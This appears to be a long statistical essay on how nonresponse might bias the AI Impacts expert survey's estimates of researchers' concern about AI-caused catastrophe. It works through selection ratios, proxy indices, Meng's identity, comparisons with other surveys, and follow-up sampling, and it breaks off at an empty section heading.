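Surveys whose results can be checked against official records show how strong direct selection can get. Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates*, examined two very large American surveys about the pandemic, one run by the Census Bureau and one by universities through Facebook. In May 2021, the surveys overestimated the share of adults who had received a COVID-19 vaccine by 14 and 17 percentage points, even after weighting for age, sex and, in the Census Bureau's case, education and race. The odds rule turns these errors into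 minimum values of k. A gap of a given size changes the odds least when it is centred on 50%, so the 17-point error requires a k of at least (58.5/41.5)², or 2.0, whatever the true uptake was. The 14-point error requires at least 1.8.

Election results give a similar estimate. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) compared the unweighted answers of confirmed voters in a 60,000-person American study with the 2024 presidential results. Estimates of Donald Trump's vote share in each state were typically off by 12 points, and almost always too low. If a candidate really had half the vote, a 12-point underestimate would mean that other voters were about 1.6 times as likely as the candidate's own voters to be in the sample.

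These cases are imperfect comparisons. Some of the error may come from false answers or from people the surveys could not reach. Being unvaccinated also probably went with a broad distrust of government and universities that has no obvious counterpart among AI researchers. Still, the cases make a k of 2 look less surprising than Christiano thought.

He also argued that a twofold effect would imply a "piranha problem". Statisticians use this name for the fact that one outcome cannot have many large, independent causes, because they would interfere with each other like piranhas in a tank. The objection is fair against a long list of effects but weak against a single one. With a 15% response rate, there could be six unrelated traits that are each shared by half of the researchers and each double the chance of answering. A seventh would require people with every trait to respond at a rate above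 100%. A researcher's opinion about the survey's subject is a strong candidate for one of the six.

A range of 0.5 to 2 is therefore easier to defend than Christiano's, at least until evidence from AI surveys themselves can narrow it. It puts the headline share between 23.5% and 55%. That interval is still 32 points wide, compared with 85 for the worst-case range, but even its lower end would refute the claim that only a small fringe of the field is worried.

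### Pattern-mixture models

The selection ratio is an example of a selection model, which starts with everyone's opinions and describes how those opinions affect the chance of answering. A pattern-mixture model instead divides people by whether they answered and describes the opinions in each group. *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (2020) writes the pattern-mixture model as the distribution of opinions given whether a person took part, multiplied by the probability of taking part. The identity P = rp + (1 − r)q is a pattern-mixture model in its simplest form.

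The advantage is that an analyst can apply it directly to averages, which the selection ratio cannot handle because it needs two groups. Respondents to ESPAI gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9%. If nonrespondents would have answered d points lower on average, the mean for everyone invited is

9 − (1 − r)d.

If d is 3 points, this is 9 − 0.8535 × 3, or 6.4%. The mean stays above 5% unless nonrespondents' average is below 4.3%, which is less than half the respondents' average.

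The analyst still has to decide how to apply such a shift to each person's answer. Subtracting 3 points from every answer would give a negative probability for someone who said 1%. Multiplying each answer by a fixed fraction avoids this, and anyone could do it with the open data from 2023, then recalculate the median and the headline share as well. The analyst could also shift odds. If the odds of holding the headline view were 1.5 times lower among nonrespondents than among respondents, q would be 29.0% and P would be 30.3%. This value of P is close to the 29.0% that a k of 1.5 gives for everyone invited, because most of the people invited were nonrespondents.

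Pattern-mixture and selection models can describe the same situation, so the choice between them depends mainly on which number people find easier to judge. A selection model uses an assumption about behaviour, such as "worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to answer", which one can compare with other surveys. The assumption in a pattern-mixture model is about beliefs, such as "nonrespondents would have said 6% instead of 9%", and is easier to discuss with someone who knows the field.

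### Indices based on proxies

Both approaches so far require the analyst to choose the amount of selection. The statisticians Roderick Little, Rebecca Andridge, Brady West and colleagues developed indices that use known traits to determine part of that amount. The analyst first uses respondents' traits to predict their opinions. This prediction, called a proxy, can also be calculated for the whole population from published totals or a lookup sample. If respondents average higher than the population on the proxy, they may also average higher on the opinion.

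How far the second imbalance follows from the first depends on a parameter that the data cannot reveal. Papers on the method call it φ, but λ avoids confusion with response propensities. At λ = 0, participation depends on the traits in the proxy and not on the opinion itself, so nonresponse is ignorable. At λ = 1, it depends on the opinion and not on the proxy. Let D be the gap in the average proxy between respondents and the population, measured in standard deviations, and c the correlation between proxy and opinion among respondents. According to West (2022), in *Evaluating Pre-Election Polling Estimates Using a New Measure of Non-Ignorable Selection Bias*, the estimated bias, in standard deviations of the opinion, is

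D × (λ + (1 − λ)c) / (λc + 1 − λ).

This reduces to Dc when λ is 0, to D when λ is 0.5, and to D/c when λ is 1. The developers suggest setting λ to 0.5 for a single estimate, and to 0 and 1 for a range.

The earlier sector example can serve as a test. Predicting each person's opinion from sector alone gives an average of 38.2% for respondents and 37.2% for everyone invited. These predictions, which serve as the proxy, have a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so D is about 0.26. The opinions themselves have a standard deviation of 48.6 points and a correlation of only 0.08 with the proxy. The table shows the estimated bias and the bias that the same D would imply with a better proxy.

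| Correlation between proxy and opinion | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (sector alone) | 1.0 points | 12.4 points | 156 points |
| 0.5 | 6.2 points | 12.4 points | 24.9 points |
| 0.9 | 11.2 points | 12.4 points | 13.8 points |

The index reproduces the one-point correction from weighting at λ = 0 but gives an impossible error of 156 points at λ = 1. A more elaborate version for percentages keeps estimates between 0% and 100%, but it can't make up for the information a weak proxy lacks. With a correlation of 0.9, though, the choice of λ hardly matters.

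When the proxy is weak, the middle column is close to arbitrary, even though it looks stable. It assumes that respondents are as unusual in their opinions as in their traits, even when the traits barely predict opinions. The direction of the correction is also questionable, because it depends on the traits used. Industry researchers are underrepresented and, in this illustration, less worried, so the index lowers the estimate of concern. A proxy based on region would raise it on the extinction questions, because people who studied in Asia responded less often and gave higher probabilities.

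Yiadom and Andridge, in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model*, suggest checking a value of λ by working out what it implies about who responds. They used a set of questions on anxiety and depression, scored from 0 to 12, which 17.7% of participants in a Census Bureau survey did not fully answer. Setting λ to 1 implied that about 75% of people with the worst possible score had left at least one question unanswered. They considered this extreme and proposed 0.75 as a more reasonable upper limit. They also found that, other things being equal, a weaker proxy implies stronger selection at the same λ. A value of k is much easier to argue about than a value of λ, and for the sector proxy, the estimate at λ = 0.5 corresponds to a k of about 1.8.

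### The data defect correlation

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng rewrites the earlier covariance formula in terms of a correlation, using the fact that a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Whether a person answered is a variable that is either 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of √(r(1 − r)), and the opinion has a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)). Substituting these gives Meng's identity:

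p − P = ρ × √((1 − r) / r) × √(P(1 − P)).

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It would be 0, on average, if respondents were a random sample.

Suppose the true headline share is 28% and the survey finds 38%. With r at 14.65%, the second factor is 2.41 and the third is 0.449, so ρ is 0.10 / (2.41 × 0.449), or about 0.09. Opinion would then account for less than 1% of the variation in who answers, but that is enough to produce the 10-point error. This ρ corresponds to a k of about 1.6. A ρ of 0.065 would lower the share who gave at least 5% from 57.8% to 50%.

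Meng's identity also leads to an effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would typically have an error this large. It is roughly

(r / (1 − r)) / ρ²,

which here comes to about 20 people, compared with the 2,704 who answered. Chooi found much the same in the American election study. State samples of between 85 and 4,222 people contained as much information about Trump's vote as random samples of 12 to 22.

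The correlation in that study was −0.0030 for confirmed Trump voters in 2024, compared with −0.0045 in Meng's analysis of 2016. These values can't be treated as typical for ESPAI, because the election samples contained only 0.02% to 0.06% of each state's population, and at such low fractions a tiny correlation causes a large error. At ESPAI's response rate, a correlation of 0.0045 would shift the headline share by only about half a percentage point. The selection ratio is better for comparing surveys because it doesn't depend on the fraction sampled.

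Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, make a different criticism of the approach. Both belonged to the Carnegie Mellon group behind the Facebook survey, one of the surveys whose errors *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) had analysed with Meng's identity. They object that the data defect correlation assesses a survey only on how well it estimates a population figure at one moment. They also object that it counts any difference between the survey and the truth as selection, including measurement error from people misreporting or misunderstanding the question. This matters for ESPAI, where the share giving at least 10% ranges from 38% to 51% depending on the question, so some of what looks like selection could be error caused by the questions AI Impacts asked.

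### How the methods did against known results

The vaccine surveys were a good test because official records later showed the true uptake. Andridge built a proxy from age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and let λ range from 0 to 1. In every wave, the index correctly indicated that the surveys overestimated uptake, and its interval contained the true figure. The surveys' own published intervals contained it only twice. Setting λ to 0.5 gave estimates close to the truth in every wave of the Facebook survey, but overcorrected the early waves of the Census Bureau's survey.

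The proxy's correlation with vaccination ranged from about 0.25 to slightly over 0.5. That was strong enough to get the direction right but too weak for precise estimates. For vaccine hesitancy, which has no official count, Andridge's intervals averaged about 40 percentage points wide for the Census Bureau survey and 30 for Facebook's.

West and Andridge also tried the index on 18 polls, nine before the 2020 US presidential election and nine before the 2015 British general election. The index removed bias better than ordinary weighting in 11 of them, but West and Andridge compared two versions of the index with only one version of weighting. The version using only demographic traits was best in seven polls, the version using all available information in four, and weighting in seven, so the results were close to even.

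The index did better on a measure that combines bias with statistical uncertainty. The full version had the lowest error in eight of the 18 polls, compared with four each for weighting and the raw figures, and two for the demographic version. No method was consistently best in Britain, where the proxies were weaker. In two of the 18 polls, every adjustment moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

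Hammon and Zinn (2025), in *Validating an Index of Selection Bias for Proportions in Non-Probability Samples*, were the first people outside the original group to evaluate the index, and their conclusions were somewhat more cautious. They tested it on an artificial self-selected sample drawn from a large German social survey, for which they knew the right answers, and then on a real online survey about politics. The index performed well overall, but only when the data met several conditions. They warn that some of its requirements may be impossible to meet or test in practice.

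Meng's identity can also correct an estimate if ρ is known from an earlier survey. Chooi applied the average ρ from 2016 to the 2024 data and reduced the typical error in estimates of Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. This worked because Trump was a candidate both times and the pattern of selection had stayed similar. Nobody can do the same for ESPAI, because no vote or register records what nonrespondents to its earlier waves thought.

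### What an AI survey would need

ESPAI meets the easier requirements. It has a defined population of known size, and AI Impacts has shown that it can look up nonrespondents. But it lacks a good proxy. Most of the traits that Grace and colleagues collected had no clear association with people's answers about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive or how it would turn out. How much people had thought about the subject was more informative. The median estimate of extinction risk was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little, but researchers can't look up how much nonrespondents have thought about it.

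Public statements are more promising. Two widely signed letters about AI risk appeared in 2023, before the survey, and their signatories could be matched with the invitation list. Suppose 5% of respondents had signed one and 90% of those signatories held the headline view, compared with about 35% of other respondents. The correlation between signing and the view would be 0.25, about the same as for the vaccine proxy in the early waves. The small share of signatories would limit the correlation.

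If 3% of nonrespondents had also signed, the index formula would give a headline share of 37.1% at λ = 0, 34.2% at λ = 0.5, and 22.5% at λ = 1. These numbers are invented, but they show that one relevant trait could give a usable range where employer and citation counts cannot.

Matching names would also directly measure selection on something close to the opinion itself. In this example, 22% of signatories and 14% of everyone else answered the survey, a selection ratio of about 1.5. Signing a public letter takes more commitment than privately giving disaster a 10% chance, so the ratio for worried researchers in general would probably be closer to 1. AI Impacts would need the invitation list, a record of who responded, and the published signatures, but not anyone's answers.

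## Evidence on whether concern about AI affects who answers

Nobody has measured the selection ratio, k, for ESPAI, but several kinds of evidence bear on it. An invited researcher became a respondent by opening the survey and then answering at least one question, so k is the product of the ratios for these two steps. If worried researchers were 1.3 times as likely as others to open the survey and 1.1 times as likely to answer once they had opened it, k would be 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43.

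Opening the survey and answering it are worth considering separately because people knew much more about the survey at the second step. Of the 18,459 people invited in 2023, 15,189 never opened the survey, so they had little besides the emails to go on. Another 492 opened it but answered nothing.

### People who opened the survey and left

The 492 who left could view up to three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third page mentioned human extinction. If they all left because they thought the risk negligible, everyone who held the headline view would have stayed, compared with 78% of the others who opened the survey, and the ratio for this step would be 1.29. For the view that an extremely bad outcome has at least a 5% chance, the ratio would be 1.42.

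At most, accounting for this step would lower the headline share among people who opened the survey from 38% to 32%, and the share giving at least 5% from 57.8% to 49%. In the AI Impacts FAQ, published in October 2025, Katja Grace calls the plausible bias here small. That is fair, though in the extreme case it would no longer be true that a majority gave at least 5%. Many of the 492 probably left before the third page, as Grace suggests, and some must have been busy. If the 492 were 20 points less likely than respondents to give at least 5%, the share among everyone who opened the survey would still be 54.8%.

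About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, although almost all of them saw two questions about extinction-level outcomes. Grace argues that if many researchers had stayed away because they expected such questions, more of those who started would have quit on reaching them. This is some evidence against a widespread aversion, but it may not apply to people who never started. Someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and expects $50 for it will put up with questions that would have put them off at the beginning.

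### What recipients could learn from the emails

If opinion affected who answered, most of that effect must therefore have occurred before people saw a question. The invitation mentioned only AI progress, but the emails included some of the organisers' names, their affiliations and links to earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients could have learned the survey's subject from these details or already known it. They say this was increasingly likely because the earlier surveys attracted so much attention. The advance announcement also invited questions, and the team discussed concerns with the researchers who replied.

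Grace doubts that many people worked it out. The 2023 invitation linked to the abstract of the 2016 paper, which is entirely about timelines, and to a web page on the 2022 survey that doesn't mention extinction until well into the text. She also points out that the 2016 survey had a somewhat higher response rate and the same 5% median for extremely bad outcomes, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts. In 2024, four respondents named her in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her.

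Grace also expects researchers who studied in the United States to know the organisers better than those who studied in Europe or Asia. If recognising the organisers made worried people more likely to respond, the US-educated group should give unusually high estimates, but on the extinction questions the highest median came from people who had studied in Asia. This counts against recognition as the main cause of the results, although real differences of opinion between regions could hide a smaller effect.

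In 2022, Grace sent the invitation under different logos and affiliations, including those of the University of Oxford, its Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its warnings about AI. All the combinations had response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. Grace takes this as a sign that the organisers' identity matters little, but notes that it was not a careful experiment. The batches were tiny, and she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time.

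Even a careful comparison of response rates would have measured the wrong thing, because a logo can change who answers without changing how many people do. Suppose 30% of researchers are worried about AI, and 9% of both the worried researchers and the others answer an invitation with no logo. With MIRI's logo, 12% of the worried researchers and 7.7% of the others answer. The overall response rate is still 9%, but k, the ratio of the two groups' rates, has gone from 1 to nearly 1.6. To detect this, AI Impacts would have to compare the survey answers from people who received each version of the invitation, not just the response rates.

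The 2023 expansion from two venues to six allows a better test of whether familiarity with the survey attracted worried researchers. If it did, respondents from the two original venues should be more worried than the rest, because researchers at the four new venues were less likely to have received an earlier survey. Of the people who opened the 2023 survey, 42% had not published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Grace and colleagues say that the groups had similar opinions, but their detailed published comparison covers only when AI will reach various milestones, and not the answers about risk, which are more relevant here.

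A vague invitation also can't prevent selection on general interest in the future of AI, which may well go with particular views about extinction.

### Removing the most interested respondents

AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. 10.3% chose "a great deal", an option illustrated with the phrase "This has been a particular interest of mine". Grace uses this figure as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work professionally on preventing AI catastrophes. She thinks such people were probably more likely to take part, and a handful of people wrote to AI Impacts to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had been invited.

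A stress test shows how much difference this group could make. Delete all of the 10.3% and assume that every one of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The shares among the remaining respondents are

(38 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) = 30.9% for a chance of at least 10%, and

(57.8 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) = 53.0% for a chance of at least 5%.

The median is still 5%. The test overcorrects, because some of the deleted respondents surely gave low probabilities, and because they are all members of the field and should be given less weight rather than removed. If they were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, the two shares would be 33.4% and 54.7%.

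Deleting a share x of respondents, all of whom hold the view, has the same effect as a selection ratio k of p / (p − x). This ratio is 1.37 (38/27.7) for the headline share and 1.22 (57.8/47.5) for the share giving at least 5%, so the test covers only fairly mild selection. The deleted group would have to be 15.6% of respondents, instead of 10.3%, for the share giving at least 5% to fall to 50%.

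The more serious limitation is that the test uses only respondents. It removes people who may have answered because the subject fascinated them, but it can't add people who ignored the survey because the subject bored them. The result would be 30.9% whether nearly all nonrespondents thought the risk negligible or none did.

The 10.3% also understates how engaged respondents were. Grace and colleagues report that 1,113 people, about 41% of those who answered the question on long-run outcomes, had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal". "A lot" meant enough to have one's own views. Only 621 people, or about 23%, had thought about it "a little" or "very little". Nobody knows the corresponding figures for nonrespondents, but a smaller share of them may well have formed views on smarter-than-human machines.

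### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

Grace's best argument concerns those 621 people. On the extinction questions, respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall. They are unlikely to have taken part out of worry, since the survey's example of "very little" was being unable to remember thinking about the subject at all.

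Unlike the stress test, this also covers some nonrespondents. If at least half of the respondents at every level of prior thought gave 5% or more, no reweighting of the levels can bring the overall share giving 5% or more below half. Even if nine out of ten nonrespondents had barely considered the subject, the median would still be at least 5%. This holds as long as the uninterested people who answered resemble the uninterested people who did not.

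That condition could fail, as it could for employer or region. Among researchers who have thought "a little" about the subject, those who found it intriguing may be more likely to answer than those who found it ridiculous.

The condition could also fail among people who have thought a lot about the subject. Respondents in this group gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions. Grace and colleagues suggest that concern may lead people to think more about the subject, which would explain the higher figure. Selection could also produce it if researchers who had considered and rejected the arguments were especially likely to refuse the survey. So although the equal medians are good evidence that enthusiasts don't dominate the sample, they are weak evidence about how many sceptics are missing from it.

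### An error in the figures on prior thought

The effect of interest on the headline share depends on how much more often interested people hold the view. Two tables in the 2023 paper contradict each other on this.

| Answers about long-run outcomes | Little or very little thought | A lot or a great deal of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an extremely good outcome more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
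| Median for an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
| Median for an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, their median must be above 10%, but the paper reports it as 5%. Both figures for extremely good outcomes also conflict with the medians. More than half of the people who had thought little reportedly gave a probability above 10%, yet their median is exactly 10%. Only 41% of those who had thought a lot reportedly gave a probability above 10%, yet their median is 15%.

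The 71% also conflicts with the headline share. If 71% of 1,113 people and 34% of 621 put the chance above 10%, that makes about 1,001 people. Only about 1,028 of all respondents gave 10% or more. That leaves about 27 of the roughly 900 people who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought, or 3%, compared with 34% and 71% in the groups on either side.

One possible explanation is that Grace and colleagues mislabelled the threshold, and the figures for extremely bad outcomes are actually the shares of respondents who gave at least 5%. For the overall total to be 57.8%, about 60% of the middle group would then need to have given at least 5%, which fits between 34% and 71%. But if only 34% of the people who had thought little gave at least 5%, their median could not be 5%. This explanation would also leave the figures for extremely good outcomes unexplained. The version the team posted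 in January 2024 has the same numbers, so the journal did not introduce the error.

The error matters for estimates of selection. If people who had thought a lot were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, they would be about 26% of those invited, compared with 41% of respondents. If they were also 12 points more likely than others to hold the headline view, correcting for their higher response rate would lower the headline share by about 2 points. With a gap of 37 points (71% against 34%), the share would fall by more than 5 points. Anyone using these percentages should first recalculate them from the anonymised answers, which AI Impacts has released. The medians of 9% and 5% on the extinction questions also support the claim that people who had thought more were more worried, so that claim doesn't depend on the faulty table.

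### Researchers who objected to the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (early 2024) quotes several researchers who disliked the survey, and includes a clear case of opinion affecting who answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took the perspective of people who expect AI to bring disaster, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist.

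The article also quotes two other critics of the survey. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because he considered the questions about extinction vague and speculative. Only one of the three critics, then, stayed away because of the survey's content. Three people whom a journalist chose to quote can't show how common each of these cases is, but they do show that a critic of the survey may still have answered it.

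Mitchell suspected that the survey would attract junior researchers, who get less email, and people keen to have their voices heard. The earlier calculations for seniority showed that the first group makes little difference. The second could raise or lower measured concern, depending on whether people who are worried about AI are keener to answer than people who aren't. Mitchell also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out conferences on AI ethics, but that omission is a problem with the choice of population and would remain if everyone invited had answered.

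Scientific American also reports that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both have ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Grace told the magazine that criticism based on this association was probably hard to prevent. The association could make sceptics who know the organisers more likely to refuse the survey and people who share the movement's worries more likely to accept, but the funding does not show that either reaction was common.

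### Asking people why they declined

To learn whether concern about AI affects who answers, AI Impacts added a link in 2024 through which people could quickly explain why they did not want to take its survey. Only 12 of the tens of thousands of people invited did so. Two of the 12 said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention going to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

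Grace says in the FAQ that this tiny poll suggested opinion might account for something like 10% of nonrespondents, though she considers even that unlikely. Two out of 12 is actually 17%, and if the 12 were a random sample of people who declined, the 95% interval would run from 2% to 48%. They were certainly not, because someone with a grievance has more reason to click on such a link than someone who is busy. But opinion may also influence people who say they had "no time", as Grace points out, since a person who cared more about the subject might have found the time.

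A simple calculation shows what different answers would imply for the 2023 results. Let b be the share of nonrespondents who refused because they objected to the survey, and suppose that they would all have given an extremely bad outcome less than 5%. If the remaining nonrespondents think like respondents, then

P = p × (1 − (1 − r)b).

| Nonrespondents who refused on principle | Gave at least 10% | Gave at least 5% | k for the headline share |
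|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 1.03 |
| 10% | 34.8% | 52.9% | 1.15 |
| 17% | 32.6% | 49.6% | 1.27 |
| 48% | 22.3% | 33.9% | 2.1 |

Grace's 10% would have a small effect, as she says, but the majority claim fails once b reaches 15.8%, just below the two-in-12 result. The poll is consistent with both a negligible bias and one that cuts the headline share almost in half, so it shows little more than that principled refusals happen.

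Combining this calculation with the stress test, by deleting every respondent who had thought a great deal about the subject and assuming that 10% of nonrespondents refused on principle, brings the headline share to about 28% and the share giving at least 5% to about 48%. This corresponds to a k of roughly 1.6 for the headline share. A larger k would require either more principled refusals than Grace thinks likely or many unconcerned researchers who ignored the email out of indifference, a possibility that AI Impacts' data don't rule out.

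### Comparing answers across surveys

Other surveys recruited researchers differently, so a large difference between their results and ESPAI's could be a sign of selection, but most also asked different questions. Besides the surveys by Zhang's and O'Donovan's groups, Grace and colleagues cite two others. The NLP Community Metasurvey, which Michael's group advertised openly, asked about a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. A 2022 forecasting tournament led by Ezra Karger asked small groups of experts about extinction.

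| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence | Median 5% each time |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019–20 | Nearly the same, mostly with a weaker definition of the machines | Median 2% |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war? | 36% agreed |
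| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% among AI experts |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |

The survey by Zhang and colleagues is the closest match, and it received 373 answers to the question about long-run outcomes. The median answer was 2%, so at most half of the respondents gave 5% or more, compared with 57.8% in the 2023 ESPAI. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap of at least 7.8 points, because the margin of error on the smaller survey is about 5 points.

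Some of the difference between the surveys may come from how they defined the machines. Most of Zhang's respondents imagined machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while ESPAI's definition covers every task. Less capable machines should make both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes less likely, but Zhang's respondents gave extremely good outcomes a median probability of 20%, twice the figure in the 2023 ESPAI. Zhang's team also gave the stronger definition to the people it recontacted from ESPAI's 2016 wave, and their overall expectations did not differ significantly from those of the other respondents. So the definition probably isn't the main cause, although the group that received the stronger one was small.

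The date of Zhang and colleagues' survey explains its result for extremely good outcomes better than its result for extremely bad ones. ESPAI's median for extremely good outcomes was 20% in 2016 and 10% in 2022 and 2023, so Zhang's 20% fits a decline in optimism after 2019. For extremely bad outcomes, opinion would have had to fall from 5% to 2% and then return to 5%. That is possible, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in researchers' overall expectations between 2016 and their own survey.

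Selection could explain the rest, but the comparison doesn't fit the usual explanation that worried researchers are more likely to answer surveys from organisers they recognise. Zhang's team was based largely at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and some of its funding also came from Open Philanthropy. Two team members, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had also worked on the 2016 ESPAI. If such connections attracted worried researchers, they should have raised the results of both surveys.

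If authors held the same views in both years and selection explained the whole gap, ESPAI's k for giving at least 5% would have to be at least 1.37 times Zhang's. Selection is unknown in both surveys, so comparing them gives only this ratio. For example, k could be 1.37 for ESPAI and 1 for Zhang, or 1 for ESPAI and 0.73 for Zhang. The comparison suggests that differences of this size can arise between surveys of similar people. A k of 1.37 is also the value at which ESPAI's majority claim fails.

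The result from O'Donovan and colleagues is the least comparable with ESPAI's, although it looks far more damaging. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which seems much more certain. If 38% of AI researchers held ESPAI's headline view, only one in 11 of them would have to name existential risk first to produce the 3.4% that O'Donovan and colleagues found. ESPAI's own respondents also expressed extreme concern more often about false information than about a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe (seventh of 11 scenarios). O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI for asking researchers to predict the future, not for who answered it.

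The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the written answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding them all to existential risk gives at most 12%, and somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. Even this total measures what researchers worry about most, not how many consider extinction a real possibility. Their answers about their main worry could be the same whether the headline share was 38% or the 17% implied by a k of 3.

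## Follow-up samples and randomised payments

The most direct way to learn what nonrespondents think is to get answers from some of them. Many will refuse again, and persuading the rest costs money, but AI Impacts could learn more about q from the answers of a few hundred nonrespondents than from any further analysis of the 2,778 people who took part. A survey team can follow up with a random sample of nonrespondents after the survey closes, or randomly vary the payment from the start and see who else answers.

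### Double sampling

In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz suggested combining a cheap postal survey with expensive in-person interviews. Interviewers then visit everyone in a random subsample of the people who did not reply by post. Because the subsample is random, its answers estimate q directly, whatever people's reasons for not replying.

Suppose AI Impacts had picked 1,000 of the 15,755 people who did not answer the question on long-run outcomes. If all of them had then answered it, and 30% had held the headline view, each would count as nearly 16 nonrespondents, and

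P = 0.0557 + 0.8535 × 0.30 = 31.2%,

with a margin of error of about 2.4 points.

Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the subsample replies, which is optimistic for people who have already ignored an invitation and four reminders. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, drop that assumption by applying worst-case bounds to the people who still do not answer. They developed the method for experiments, but it works equally well for a single percentage. If a share f of the subsample replies, and a share h of those people hold the view, then q is at least fh and at most fh + (1 − f). The bounds on P are therefore

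rp + (1 − r)fh and rp + (1 − r)(fh + 1 − f),

which are (1 − r)(1 − f) apart. If 60% of the subsample replies, the width is 0.8535 × 0.40, or 34 points, compared with 85 without a follow-up. The table assumes that 30% of the people who reply hold the headline view.

| Share of the subsample that replies | Bounds on the headline share | Width |
|---|---|---|
| No follow-up | 5.6% to 90.9% | 85 points |
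| 20% | 10.7% to 79.0% | 68 points |
| 40% | 15.8% to 67.0% | 51 points |
| 60% | 20.9% to 55.1% | 34 points |
| 80% | 26.1% to 43.1% | 17 points |
| 100% | 31.2% | none |

These figures leave out sampling error, which would widen the range in the 60% row to roughly 19% to 57% with a subsample of 1,000, and to 18% to 59% with 300. So it is much better to pursue a few hundred people persistently than to send several thousand another email. Even at $500 each, 180 replies from 300 people would cost $90,000, less than the roughly $139,000 that AI Impacts' 2023 respondents could claim in total.

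A 60% reply rate would be barely enough to show, before accounting for sampling error, that at least a fifth of the people invited held the headline view. It would probably not be enough to support the majority claim, which needs a q of at least 48.7%. The lower bound would reach that level only if 81% of the people who replied gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

It is unclear whether 60% is achievable. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, doubts that double sampling is feasible, because even academic surveys that run for months struggle to get responses from 40% of people. However, Coppock and colleagues cite several studies with relatively high response rates in follow-ups. AI Impacts could improve its chances by asking nonrespondents a single question instead of 16 minutes' worth.

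Double sampling requires what Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability, which means that people give the same answer in the follow-up as they would have given in the original survey. A large payment could change their answers, and so could using a phone call instead of a web form or leaving out the questions that came before. If AI Impacts contacted the 2023 nonrespondents now, it would learn what they think after three more years of AI progress, so a follow-up has to come soon after the original survey.

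### Müller and Bostrom's attempt

An early survey of AI experts, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), included a small follow-up of nonrespondents. In 2012 and 2013, 170 of 549 people responded (31%). Müller and Bostrom had urged people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". They later pressed some nonrespondents to answer, but only a handful did.

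A handful of answers can support only weak conclusions. Suppose three nonrespondents give in and answer, and all three expect human-level AI sooner than the typical respondent. The 95% interval for the share of such nonrespondents who expect this runs from 29% to 100%. That would refute the claim that all nonrespondents are sceptics, but most of them still could be. The three would also be the people most willing to yield to pressure.

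The response rates for the four groups in the survey are more informative.

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean probability of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek association for AI | 250 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

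People in the first two groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. They answered far more often than the others and were far more worried. The overall mean was 18%, but weighting the groups by the number of people invited lowers it to about 12%. Müller and Bostrom had contacted the Greek association through its mailing list and could not tell which members had replied. That group accounted for 224 of the 379 missing responses, so a follow-up of known nonrespondents would have missed most of the people who did not reply.

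### What random payments reveal

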